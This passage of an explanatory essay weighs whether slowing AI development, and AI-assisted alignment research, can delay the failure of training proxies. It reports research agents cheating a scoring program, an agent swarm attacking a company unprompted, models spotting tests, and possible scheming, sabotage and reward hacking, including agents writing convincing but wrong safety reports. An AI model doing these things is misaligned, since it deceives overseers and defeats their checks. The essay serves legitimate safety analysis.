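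Saving restraint for the sweet spot makes sense if society can slow AI development only for a limited time in total. But Carlsmith also points out that early restraint may make later restraint easier, because governments and companies get practice at it. He adds that people have good reason to distrust developers who race towards danger and promise to slow down at the last moment. He concludes that the case for saving restraint is not decisive.

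A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that it treats capability as a single scale and doesn't specify whose systems it is measuring. Carlsmith replied that he had simplified on purpose. The objection still matters, because one company may pause in the sweet spot while a competitor continues past it. A sturdier proxy has the same limitation, since it protects only the systems trained on it.

### Whether help comes before danger

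The alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in the discussion of Leike's proposal that the prospect of weak AI systems helping with alignment was a significant part of his optimism. He considered preparing to get good research out of early systems about as important as doing the research directly. He also saw many ways delegating the work could fail.

As Christiano describes Yudkowsky's view, any AI system smart enough to help with alignment will already be smart enough that it will inevitably try to kill people. Christiano didn't think Yudkowsky had really explained why. He guessed that Yudkowsky expects AI systems to start improving themselves explosively before they become very good at other research. There would then be little time between a system being too weak to help and being too strong to control.

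Christiano expects self-improvement to become critical at about the time AI systems surpass people at advancing AI. Though optimistic, he gave roughly even odds that this would happen before the corresponding progress on alignment. He also noted that Yudkowsky had once expected it to be very hard to get an AI to understand human language and to tell which effects of a plan people care about. Language models could do both long before they were dangerous. This is some evidence that useful abilities can come early, though understanding a request is much easier than solving alignment.

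Other critics object to the logic of the plan. Carlsmith quotes a 2024 work by Leahy and colleagues, who call using AI for alignment an "ordering error" because AI must be aligned before people can use it safely and effectively. They complain that such plans assume alignment gets solved at some point without anyone proposing how. According to Carlsmith, MIRI's leaders thought in early 2024 that people shouldn't attempt the problem at all at their present level of intelligence and wanted to enhance human intelligence first, which would probably require a much longer delay.

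The sweet spot is a partial answer to Leahy and colleagues, because people can get some work out of an imperfectly aligned system that can't overpower them. Such a system might still sabotage the research, so limiting its power doesn't make its results trustworthy.

One participant in the 2022 discussion guessed that AI systems would do useful alignment work for five to ten years or more before becoming deceptive. He noted that language models didn't yet show warning signs such as awareness of how they were trained. Some warning signs appeared sooner than his guess suggests. By 2026, Anthropic had found that Claude Opus 4.6 could often tell a test from real use, and that July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an equally misaligned but more capable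 swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

None of this shows that AI can overpower humanity, and the systems of 2026 already do some alignment research. Yudkowsky's claim therefore looks too strong if it covers every kind of help. It may still hold for the most important help, if the hardest alignment problems require much more capable systems. If Amodei's warning is right, the period when AI can help with alignment research but can't yet overpower humanity may also be short.

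### Automated researchers on measurable failures

The best evidence that AI can help comes from an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behavior:

- agreeing with a user's false belief
- complying with harmful requests in disguise
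- obeying instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deceiving people
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- showing social bias
- violating privacy
- hacking a reward
- concealing uncertainty

Five agents worked on one failure at a time, starting from other agents' survey of earlier research. Each agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result. The agents could see one another's methods and scores. They stopped after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores levelled off.

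For each test, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

(score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. A method scored zero overall if there was even one test on which it brought no improvement. Like pessimistic scoring in an ensemble, this kept a high score on one test from hiding a failure on another. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly weakened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents weren't allowed to use test questions or copy the behavior of a stronger model.

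Scores rose for all ten failures. In each case, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the originals. They also reduced bad behavior in almost every comparison when an auditing program called Petri tried to provoke it in conversations of up to five turns. The variety of tests mattered, because agents that optimized for only one test found no methods that worked on others. The improvements were often far from complete. On agreement with false beliefs, the full system closed only about a quarter of the gap in the runs that Chen and colleagues used to study its components.

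Twenty-eight researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' best method was the best of about 150 attempts, so its score was probably partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a separate experiment, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

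They also had a weaker model try to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours devising training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some but not most of its alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the best version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had optimized for that same audit, so the score may overstate how well its data worked.

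A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 runs (2.4%), and Chen and colleagues excluded them. In 26 of these runs, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score through random variation. In ten, it imitated the format of a test in its training data, and in eight, it tried to mislead the program that approved methods. Some runs involved more than one kind of cheating.

A better method may be only days away if it means further reducing a failure that people can already measure. Such improvements delay the failure of proxies but don't prevent it. Chen and colleagues' agents optimized test scores, which are themselves proxies, and the team didn't check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A steady supply of such fixes could still be valuable, because it would raise the pressure that proxies can withstand each year.

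The agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is unknown or has no test. Chen and colleagues also expect progress to slow as the failures get harder. Some may appear only when a system works on a task for days, so trying each fix would take a long, expensive experiment. Capability research gets easier feedback, so alignment methods could fall behind even while they improve.

### Research without a score

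In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Opus 4.8, a much less structured job. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to write a paper answering it. The original authors, who had spent months on the same problems, then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

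The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the human authors, but dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course.

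Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of resources doesn't explain their failures. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the research. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

Two papers are a small sample, and neither experiment tested alignment research in particular. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues planned to repeat the test with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, so the result may soon be out of date. For now, the two studies suggest that what an agent can contribute depends heavily on whether it has a good score to optimize.

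This limits how much AI can shorten the wait. Suppose half of alignment research is engineering and the other half is deciding what to study and what the results mean. Agents that did the engineering ten times as fast would make the research only 1.8 times as fast overall, and even instant engineering would only double the overall speed. To make research five times as fast, as in the sweet spot example, AI would have to take over at least 80% of the work.

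AI companies report larger benefits, mostly for research on capabilities. OpenAI claimed in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and credited much of the gain to AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

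Neither figure measures how much faster alignment research has become. If optimization pressure also grew twice as fast, the ensemble's 1.9 years would shrink to about 11 months, and alignment research would have to move twice as fast to make the same progress in that time.

### How long to prepare for

A group at MIRI has made the best-known case for a very long delay. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) sets out a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards AI much smarter than people. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, monitor those above 10^22 and restrict research that makes AI more capable.

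They want governments to prepare for a halt that could last decades. They write that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They give no forecast for alignment research because they think nobody knows how long it will take, and they note that leaders who have prepared for a long halt can still end it early.

Under their suggested conditions for ending it, the checking alone might take years. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in their field, and experts would have to agree that the methods work on superhuman systems. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a carefully monitored global project to build the new systems.

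Scher and colleagues concede that automated alignment research might work if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but they still call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Early systems may be too weak to solve the hard problems quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to create. They also think it unlikely that the early systems will be aligned, or that people can get useful work out of them if they aren't.

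They want to stop before AI can automate AI research because, they argue, nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as what they train, which requires more intrusive rules. Stopping that early means giving up much of the help that Carlsmith hopes to get in the sweet spot. If that help made research five times faster, as in the invented example, work that takes two years with it would take ten without it.

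The loss would be smaller now than it would have been earlier, because the treaty would let people keep using existing AI. Opus 4.8 has already found fixes for measurable failures, and a half-hour training run on one processor uses thousands of times less computation than the level that would trigger monitoring.

Amodei favors slowing down now because he considers current models an excellent source of insight into alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He believes that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical capability, if developers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

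Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considers this far too short. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, even if AI speeds up safety research. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China.

These estimates differ partly because they are for different levels of safety. Amodei's extra year or two is for greatly reducing the risk, whereas Lifland's estimate is for reaching high confidence that superhuman AI will be aligned. None of the estimates is based on a measured rate of progress in alignment. An ensemble might delay proxy failure by one to three years, which would roughly match Amodei's figure but fall well short of the others.

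Slowing AI development also buys only limited time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. A company can improve its own training proxies without anyone else's consent, but it gains little if a competitor's system fails first.

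### How developers have used their pauses

A delay helps alignment only if someone uses the time to work on it. Amodei's September essay lists four uses for the time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*: better day-to-day operations, alignment, research into what happens inside models, and more testing. He doesn't ask companies to stop training models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to slow its pace.

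OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Halting a rollout doesn't by itself slow research inside the company or reassign anyone to alignment work.

Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, Lotz (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explains that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

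Lifland's forecasting model predicts that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. Even so, counting the full six weeks as bought time would be a mistake, because delaying one stage of development doesn't delay AI as a whole by the same amount.

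Lifland expects more from a waiting period before a company may use a new model for its own AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Lifland predicts that if Anthropic kept this rule throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These delays are medians of very uncertain forecasts.

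Moving researchers to alignment could matter more than changing the training schedule. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post reads Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic is transferring a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. This would increase the alignment work done each month and take some effort away from capabilities, whether or not the training schedule changed. But the commenter gives no number, so it is impossible to tell how much alignment research the company gained.

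In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still describes stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that companies can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build it safely or how Anthropic would find out if they couldn't.

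Outside evaluators could check how companies spend the time by comparing the staff and computing power devoted to alignment before and during the delay, and by testing whether the next model's alignment improved. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give evaluators roughly the access that employees have, but Mowshowitz reports that the companies haven't delivered all of it, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, but Anthropic itself will judge that progress.

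## Whether AI-assisted alignment research can be trusted

AI systems could shorten the wait for better alignment methods, but developers have to train those systems too. Nobody can directly measure whether an argument for an AI's safety is correct, so developers may reward research agents for human reviewers' approval as a proxy for correctness. Under enough optimization pressure, an agent could learn to write reports that convince reviewers but are wrong. Developers who delayed one proxy's failure to wait for this research would then be relying on another proxy that fails in the same way.

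If AI-assisted research produces an alignment method that only looks sound, people could be worse off than with no help. Developers may push their systems much harder because they believe the problem is solved, whereas without a new method they would know that they still depend on the old proxy and could hold back.

### Whether judging is easier than inventing

Leike's plan in his 2022 post *Alignment MVP* relied on people recognizing good research that they couldn't have produced themselves. Commenters on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, the forum post that shared the plan, argued at length about whether people can do this. Wentworth objected that rewarding strategies for looking promising to a reviewer also rewards strategies that fool the reviewer. He argued that judging a proposal is no easier than inventing one when Goodhart's law is the main problem.

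Wentworth supported this with a counting argument. Of all the possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would accept as a good alignment proposal, the correct ones must also meet a further, complicated condition. In such a large space, each condition of that kind shrinks the number of candidates exponentially, so convincing but wrong proposals vastly outnumber convincing and correct ones. He thought that giving the reviewer assistance would make little difference to this argument.

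Another participant gave an example with invented figures. Suppose 2^200 possible proposals would convince a reviewer and 2^100 of them are correct. A system that picked a convincing proposal at random would have about a one in 10^30 chance of picking a correct one. Each *bit* of selection halves the number of candidates, so the system would need another 100 bits of selection for correctness. Selecting harder for how convincing a proposal looks can't provide those bits, though the participant thought it plausible that something else could.

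Christiano replied that nobody knows how much trouble Goodhart's law causes in alignment research, because this varies between technical fields. He said that in mathematics, physics and computer science, people recognize good work far more easily than they produce it. In other fields, everything depends on complicated judgements, and recognizing good work is only a little easier than producing it. He placed alignment in between. Wentworth answered that judging is easy only in fields that have found definitions he calls True Names for their central concepts, and that alignment has not. Christiano thought that people could also recognize such definitions more easily than they could come up with them.

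Christiano also pointed out that the counting argument applies equally to human researchers. If it were decisive, almost everything people wrote to look like good alignment research would be persuasive but bad, a conclusion he called "kind of true and kind of not true". He thought it more informative to imagine handing the research to sociopaths.

Wentworth thought human research differs from AI research because people can observe their own thinking as they write. They can therefore trust the process as well as the result, and they can show that process to others. An AI may think so differently from people that it would find it easier to fake a line of reasoning they can follow than to use one. Another participant said that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to have been selected for looking secure without being secure.

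The counting argument is weaker than its huge numbers make it seem, because no system picks at random among all the proposals that could convince a reviewer. A language model that has learned from careful researchers starts with proposals that are much more likely to be right than a random pick. One participant therefore suggested having AI imitate existing alignment research without rewarding it for approval, which would make the problem no worse than it is with human work. But developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, and rewarding approval can move a model away from that starting point, so the danger depends on how far it moves.

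A short calculation shows what matters. If a share p of an agent's proposals is good, and reviewers accept a share a of the good ones and b of the bad ones, then the share of accepted proposals that are good is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose 10% of proposals are good, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Two thirds of the accepted proposals are then good. If training teaches the agent to write bad proposals that reviewers accept half the time, that share falls to 17%, even though reviewers still accept 90% of the good ones. Wentworth worries that training raises the rate at which reviewers accept bad proposals, while Christiano hopes that careful review keeps it low.

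### How long reviewers look

Christiano accepted that fooling someone is obviously easier than doing good work if the review is short, but he expected this to change rapidly in long reviews where equally well-informed critics point out flaws. The participant who had supplied the figures guessed that 2^300 proposals might convince a reviewer in a training run, 2^250 might convince Christiano after a day's thought, 2^200 after a month and 2^150 after five years. If 2^100 are correct, even after five years only about one convincing proposal in 10^15 would be right. These numbers are guesses and assume a random choice among convincing proposals, so only their direction means much.

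Training needs so many judgements that most must be quick. An agent therefore learns mainly from the kind of review that is easiest to fool, even if experts later study its finished work for weeks. Careful study also uses up bought time. A team that checks one proposal at a time and spends a month on each can check only 23 in the 23 months that the earlier ensemble gained.

Christiano summarized Wentworth's position as the claim that judging is no easier than inventing until the judge is nearly perfect, and called it obviously wrong. Wentworth agreed that this was the crux of their disagreement. Christiano's view implies that every improvement in review makes AI research somewhat more trustworthy, while Wentworth's implies that most improvements achieve little.

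### Lessons from cryptography

One participant worried that if people can't judge proposals, researchers will struggle to convince anyone that a good human proposal is worth using. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked in cryptography, thought people would instead be too easy to convince, because they readily believe informal arguments with hidden flaws, as the histories of philosophy and cryptography show. He thought formalizing an argument would help little, because someone still has to argue informally that the formal concepts match what people care about. He also thought that even people who had learned to distrust persuasive arguments wouldn't know when to stop looking for flaws and switch the system on.

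Christiano had no doubt that recognizing a good cipher, or a good attack on one, is easier than inventing it. He said that many of the historical mistakes involved fairly obvious gaps, and that people would have looked for something better if AI had made the search easy.

Wei Dai answered with the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. He guessed that designing it took about a tenth as much effort as learning to recognize a good cipher, which included discovering the attacks a cipher must resist. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. If the ratio is similar for alignment, an AI that wrote proposals instantly but left people to learn how to judge them would reduce the total effort by only about 9%.

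AI could also help people learn to judge, for example by finding attacks, since an attack that works is easy to recognize. Cryptography gives some support to both men, because cheap labor can expose many flaws, but running out of attacks doesn't prove that no flaws remain. Wei Dai added that cryptography is easier than alignment, and that philosophy may be the better comparison.

### AI systems as critics

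Leike agreed that people would eventually find it very hard to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He separated two claims about how well people can judge proposals. The stronger is that unaided people can avoid accepting any bad proposal. Rejecting many good ones is acceptable under this claim, because more computing power can produce more proposals. In the example above, reviewers who accepted only 45% of good proposals and 0.5% of bad ones would raise the share of good work among accepted proposals from 67% to 91%.

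If the stronger claim were true, ordinary training on human feedback would in principle be enough to align the first AI researchers. Leike thought it was probably false, though he was less sure it was false for the first systems able to do useful alignment work. He was optimistic about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance can judge proposals better than they can produce them. His example in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, is a large program with subtle bugs. People are bad at finding such bugs, but if a second model points one out, they can check much more easily whether it is real.

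In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike later listed among his reasons for optimism that evaluation is easier than generation, and held that this applies to alignment research too. A forum writer doubted a similar claim, arguing that researchers tend to remember the bad papers they correctly rejected, but that being able to spot bad papers doesn't show they can tell adequate work from excellent work.

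AI critics pointed out many of the flaws in the agent-written papers that Kirgis and colleagues studied, so the weaker claim has some support. But confirming the flaws a critic reports doesn't show that it found them all, and a critic trained much like the writer may miss the same things, just as members of an evaluator ensemble can share errors. AI criticism may itself be a delaying remedy. A participant in the 2022 discussion expected assisted review to fail on some problems and wondered how soon Goodhart's law would make it unreliable, but thought that models might help enough before then.

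### Misleading research without sabotage

The 2022 discussion was partly about systems that try to deceive people. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research can go catastrophically wrong even if no agent is *scheming*, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

In one plan, each generation of agents helps people study the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the agent. The plan works only if the first agent isn't scheming and every later assessment is sound. If each assessment independently had a 5% chance of containing an unnoticed fatal error, the chance of at least one such error in ten generations would be about 40%.

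Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with errors that leave people wrongly confident, more than with the chance that an automated program might fail to find any alignment method, because people would know about that failure. They expect these errors in *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. People can reliably decide whether a photograph shows a bus, even though that task is fuzzy, but they may well misjudge what an experiment on a small model implies about a much stronger one.

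Capabilities researchers can usually train a model, measure its performance and try again, but alignment researchers can't safely deploy a powerful AI in a dangerous situation to see whether it misbehaves. They have to study proxies instead, such as honesty tests or signals inside the model, and then judge how far to trust the results.

Early on, people would make most of the judgements and agents would run the experiments. But even a routine job such as testing a model for bad behavior involves many small choices about what to look for and how to report the results. Later, agents would invent their own measures of alignment, and a flaw in one would affect all the research that optimized for it.

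Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on correcting errors of judgement after the fact, because an overly optimistic assessment might lead developers to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake. Human science has always contained such errors, but physics recovered from them because researchers could test their ideas repeatedly. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity forced them to abandon it.

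This again relies on the premise of irreversibility, which matters less for today's systems. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, so the first generations of a plan like this might be corrected a good deal.

### Why AI errors may be harder to catch

Human researchers make undetected errors as well, so the case against automation depends on AI errors being harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this:

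- Training rewards work that people approve of, so the remaining errors are mostly of the kinds that reviewers miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might call a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model it is testing that this is a test.
- Agents share weights, data and training methods, so their results tend to be wrong together.
- Agents can produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry and may overlook connections between results.
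- Methods for aligning superhuman AI may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

These are arguments rather than measurements, and some have more support than others. Experiments on reward models show that optimization concentrates errors where the judge is weak, and that AI judges share mistakes. The prediction about arguments that humans can't understand concerns systems that don't exist yet.

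AI research also has the advantage that developers can more easily test an agent's reliability by giving it problems whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research completed after the agent's training data ends, or tasks that an expert can judge but the reviewers in the experiment can't. They also propose having one team instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team looks for them with AI help.

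Suppose the second team found 80 of 100 hidden errors. Review could still miss more than one in five errors in real work, because training on approval selects for errors that escape review. The test would give a better estimate if the hidden errors came from agents trained against the same reviewers.

### When correct studies add up to false assurance

An overall assessment can be badly wrong even if no single study is. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten fail, and someone who treated them as independent evidence will be far too confident.

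Suppose people initially think there is a 50% chance that an agent is scheming. A harmless agent passes every test, while a scheming one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has a chance of only 1 in 1,024 of passing all ten, and ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a probability q that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent passes every test. After n passes, the probability that the agent is scheming is

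(q + (1 − q)/2^n) / (1 + q + (1 − q)/2^n).

If the theory has a 10% chance (q) of being wrong, the probability of scheming after ten passed tests is 9%, about 90 times what it would be if the tests were independent. Further tests of the same kind hardly help, because they can't bring the probability below q/(1 + q), or about 9%. More research reduces the risk only if it tests the theory or doesn't rely on it.

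Some connections between studies are easy to see, such as the use of the same technique, but others are harder to find. A group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated, and the pattern of dependence can change suddenly. For example, if a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this couldn't happen fails at once.

Safety engineers sometimes map such connections in diagrams called Bayesian belief networks, which Bowkis and colleagues think may help. But a network can only include the connections somebody has thought of. Asking an agent to pick a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust the agent's choice.

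### Training better AI researchers

Bowkis and colleagues see two alternatives to rewarding human approval, and neither is ready.

One approach is *generalization*, in which developers train agents on tasks that people can judge and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. For example, to produce an agent that can design experiments revealing whether a model is honest, developers might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. The agent might learn a lot about what drives a model's behavior. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, it learns to predict flawed tests, and nobody can directly check how well it designs such experiments.

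Bowkis and colleagues doubt that AI's success at writing shows that skills carry over to fuzzy tasks in general, because people can judge writing fairly reliably and so can train models on it directly. Relying on generalization would require either a theory good enough to predict what agents learn or a better way to judge work on the real task.

The other alternative, *scalable oversight*, tries to provide that better judgement. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim until a person has to judge only one decisive point. Other methods break a large question into smaller ones and combine the answers. Experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions, such as how well the results of an experiment on one model apply to another. Breaking up the question helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true in alignment research.

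How to combine the answers is also an unsolved problem. Existing methods work best when the conclusion follows logically from the parts, as in a proof. In a safety assessment, the parts are probabilities with shared sources of error, so a method could get every part right and still give false assurance, as with the ten papers. Bowkis and colleagues therefore want researchers to develop methods that account for correlation and to test them on problems with known answers.

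Another proposal is to have agents regularly replace a large body of research with a few new, highly informative studies. Developers would score these studies by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would then have less to check and fewer correlations to untangle. But a good score shows only that the new studies reflect the original conclusions, including any that are wrong.

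### Starting with research that people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith aims for AI that does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. With such systems, people could do at least as well as with human labor alone, and much faster. He analyzes many ways the plan could fail, beginning with the difficulty of evaluating research from AIs that aren't working against people. He considers failure "unfortunately plausible" but thinks people have a real chance of success.

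Carlsmith is most optimistic about research that people can check through experiments, formal methods or both. To address the evaluation problem, he would have AI do a huge amount of this research first, and then use the results to help automate *conceptual* alignment research, which is harder to check. Experiments could, for instance, improve the methods for training and overseeing the agents that later do conceptual work.

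A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* objected that empirical and conceptual research don't separate neatly. Scientists may puzzle over conflicting measurements because one of them depends on a false assumption they may not realize they have made. Finding such mistakes is conceptual work, and the commenter expected that some of Carlsmith's examples of empirical alignment research don't measure what their authors think they do.

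This objection weakens Carlsmith's plan but doesn't defeat it. An experiment that rests on a false assumption can still produce a surprising result that exposes the assumption, whereas a purely conceptual argument may never be tested in this way. Researchers also disagree about how much checkable work can achieve. Some expect ordinary experiments on AI systems to make the systems that take over the research much safer, while others suspect that most of the necessary work is of another kind.

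Another critic noticed that it is unclear when automation counts as complete. If people still have to judge whether the research fits together into a workable plan, computing power alone can't produce alignment research quickly. If AI makes that judgement too, people are already trusting it with one of the hardest tasks to check.

Some kinds of alignment research largely escape the problem, because the check doesn't depend on whether a report sounds convincing:

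| Research | How people can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Software verifies every step | Whether the theorem describes real AI systems |
| Attack on a safety measure | Someone else repeats the attack | How many other attacks exist |
| Fix for a measurable failure | New tests that the agent never saw | Failures that the tests don't cover |
| Example of dangerous behavior | Someone else reproduces it | How often it would happen in ordinary use |
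| Argument that a stronger AI will be safe | Expert judgement | Whether the experts are right |

The fixes that Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found belong in the third row and can extend a delay. To end the delay safely, people also need a sound argument that the next system will be safe, which is the kind of research they are least able to check.

Evidence of danger is easier to trust than evidence of safety, because one reproducible case shows that a model can misbehave, but no number of good results rules it out. An agent rewarded for finding problems could exaggerate them with contrived examples, but other researchers can inspect the examples. Carlsmith considers automated research extremely useful for producing evidence of danger, even if neither people nor AI can solve alignment in time. If that evidence persuades companies or governments to slow down, automated research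 can buy more time even before anyone trusts its results enough to end the delay.

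## Whether the end of the delay can be seen, survived or postponed again

Evidence that a proxy is failing helps only if people get it in time to act. Suppose a remedy will keep a proxy working for between 12 and 36 months, with failure equally likely at any time in that range. If the failure gives clear warning, developers can use the proxy until the warning comes, which is 24 months on average. Without warning, developers who accept a 10% risk of running past the failure have to stop after 14.4 months, so the same remedy gives them almost ten months less use.

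The size of the loss from a failure matters even more. Using the proxy for another month is worthwhile if the benefit of that month is greater than the chance of failure during it multiplied by the loss from failure. If the loss equals the benefit of six good months, developers can accept a monthly risk of up to about 17%. If it equals the benefit of a century of good months, the limit is about 0.08%. A monthly risk of 1% would be minor in the first case but far too high in the second, and no experiment on proxies so far could establish a risk as low as 0.08%. If people can reverse a failure, they also learn where the breaking point was and can choose the next limit with better information.

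### Sudden and gradual failure

The gold scores Gao and colleagues measured rose and fell smoothly, so regular checks against an outside measure would have caught the decline early. Other proxies fail abruptly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They trained agents of different sizes on the proxies and measured the true reward separately. Depending on the setting, the largest agents had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

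The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases it dropped sharply as the agents became more capable, a change Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In one traffic simulation, people wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents slowed the traffic slightly so that cars could merge onto the highway. Larger agents stopped the merging cars. Average speed rose because most cars were already on the highway, but the people on the ramp were stuck.

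The smaller agents' results gave little warning of this, and Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating visible trends won't catch every such failure. A strong correlation between proxy and true reward doesn't offer much protection either, since most of their cases had one. But these were small agents in simulations, and the drop came between one size of agent and the next. A developer tracking only the proxy would have seen the proxy score rise, but measuring the true reward of each new agent before using it would still have revealed the drop.

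A sudden jump in the proxy's own score can sometimes warn of failure, even when accuracy can't be measured. *Cooper* (2025) describes a language model trained on mathematics against a fixed reward model. Around training step 120, its accuracy on a standard test fell from 58% to below 52%, while its reward jumped to nearly 1. But according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, failure in large models rarely looks like a total collapse, because the models learn to look good under evaluation. Agreement within an ensemble can't replace an outside measure, since its members can agree while making the same errors.

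*SimHack* (2026) tries to forecast the onset of reward hacking before training begins. It defines onset as the first training step at which at least half of a model's attempts involve hacking. In its programming experiments, hacking developed very differently from the same starting model under different training settings, and a higher initial rate of hacking didn't necessarily mean an earlier onset. Developers therefore can't work out how much time they have from the initial rate alone. The SimHack simulator learns from a few complete training runs and predicts what would happen under untried settings.

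With a reliable forecast of this kind, developers would know when the delay will end, at least for forms of hacking they already know how to detect. They would still need a threshold much lower than one half if a single successful hack could do serious harm.

### When cheating spreads

A failing proxy may also damage a model's behavior beyond the task it scores. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that broader misbehavior appeared along with reward hacking in production training, and in 2026 researchers have continued to study how hacking spreads.

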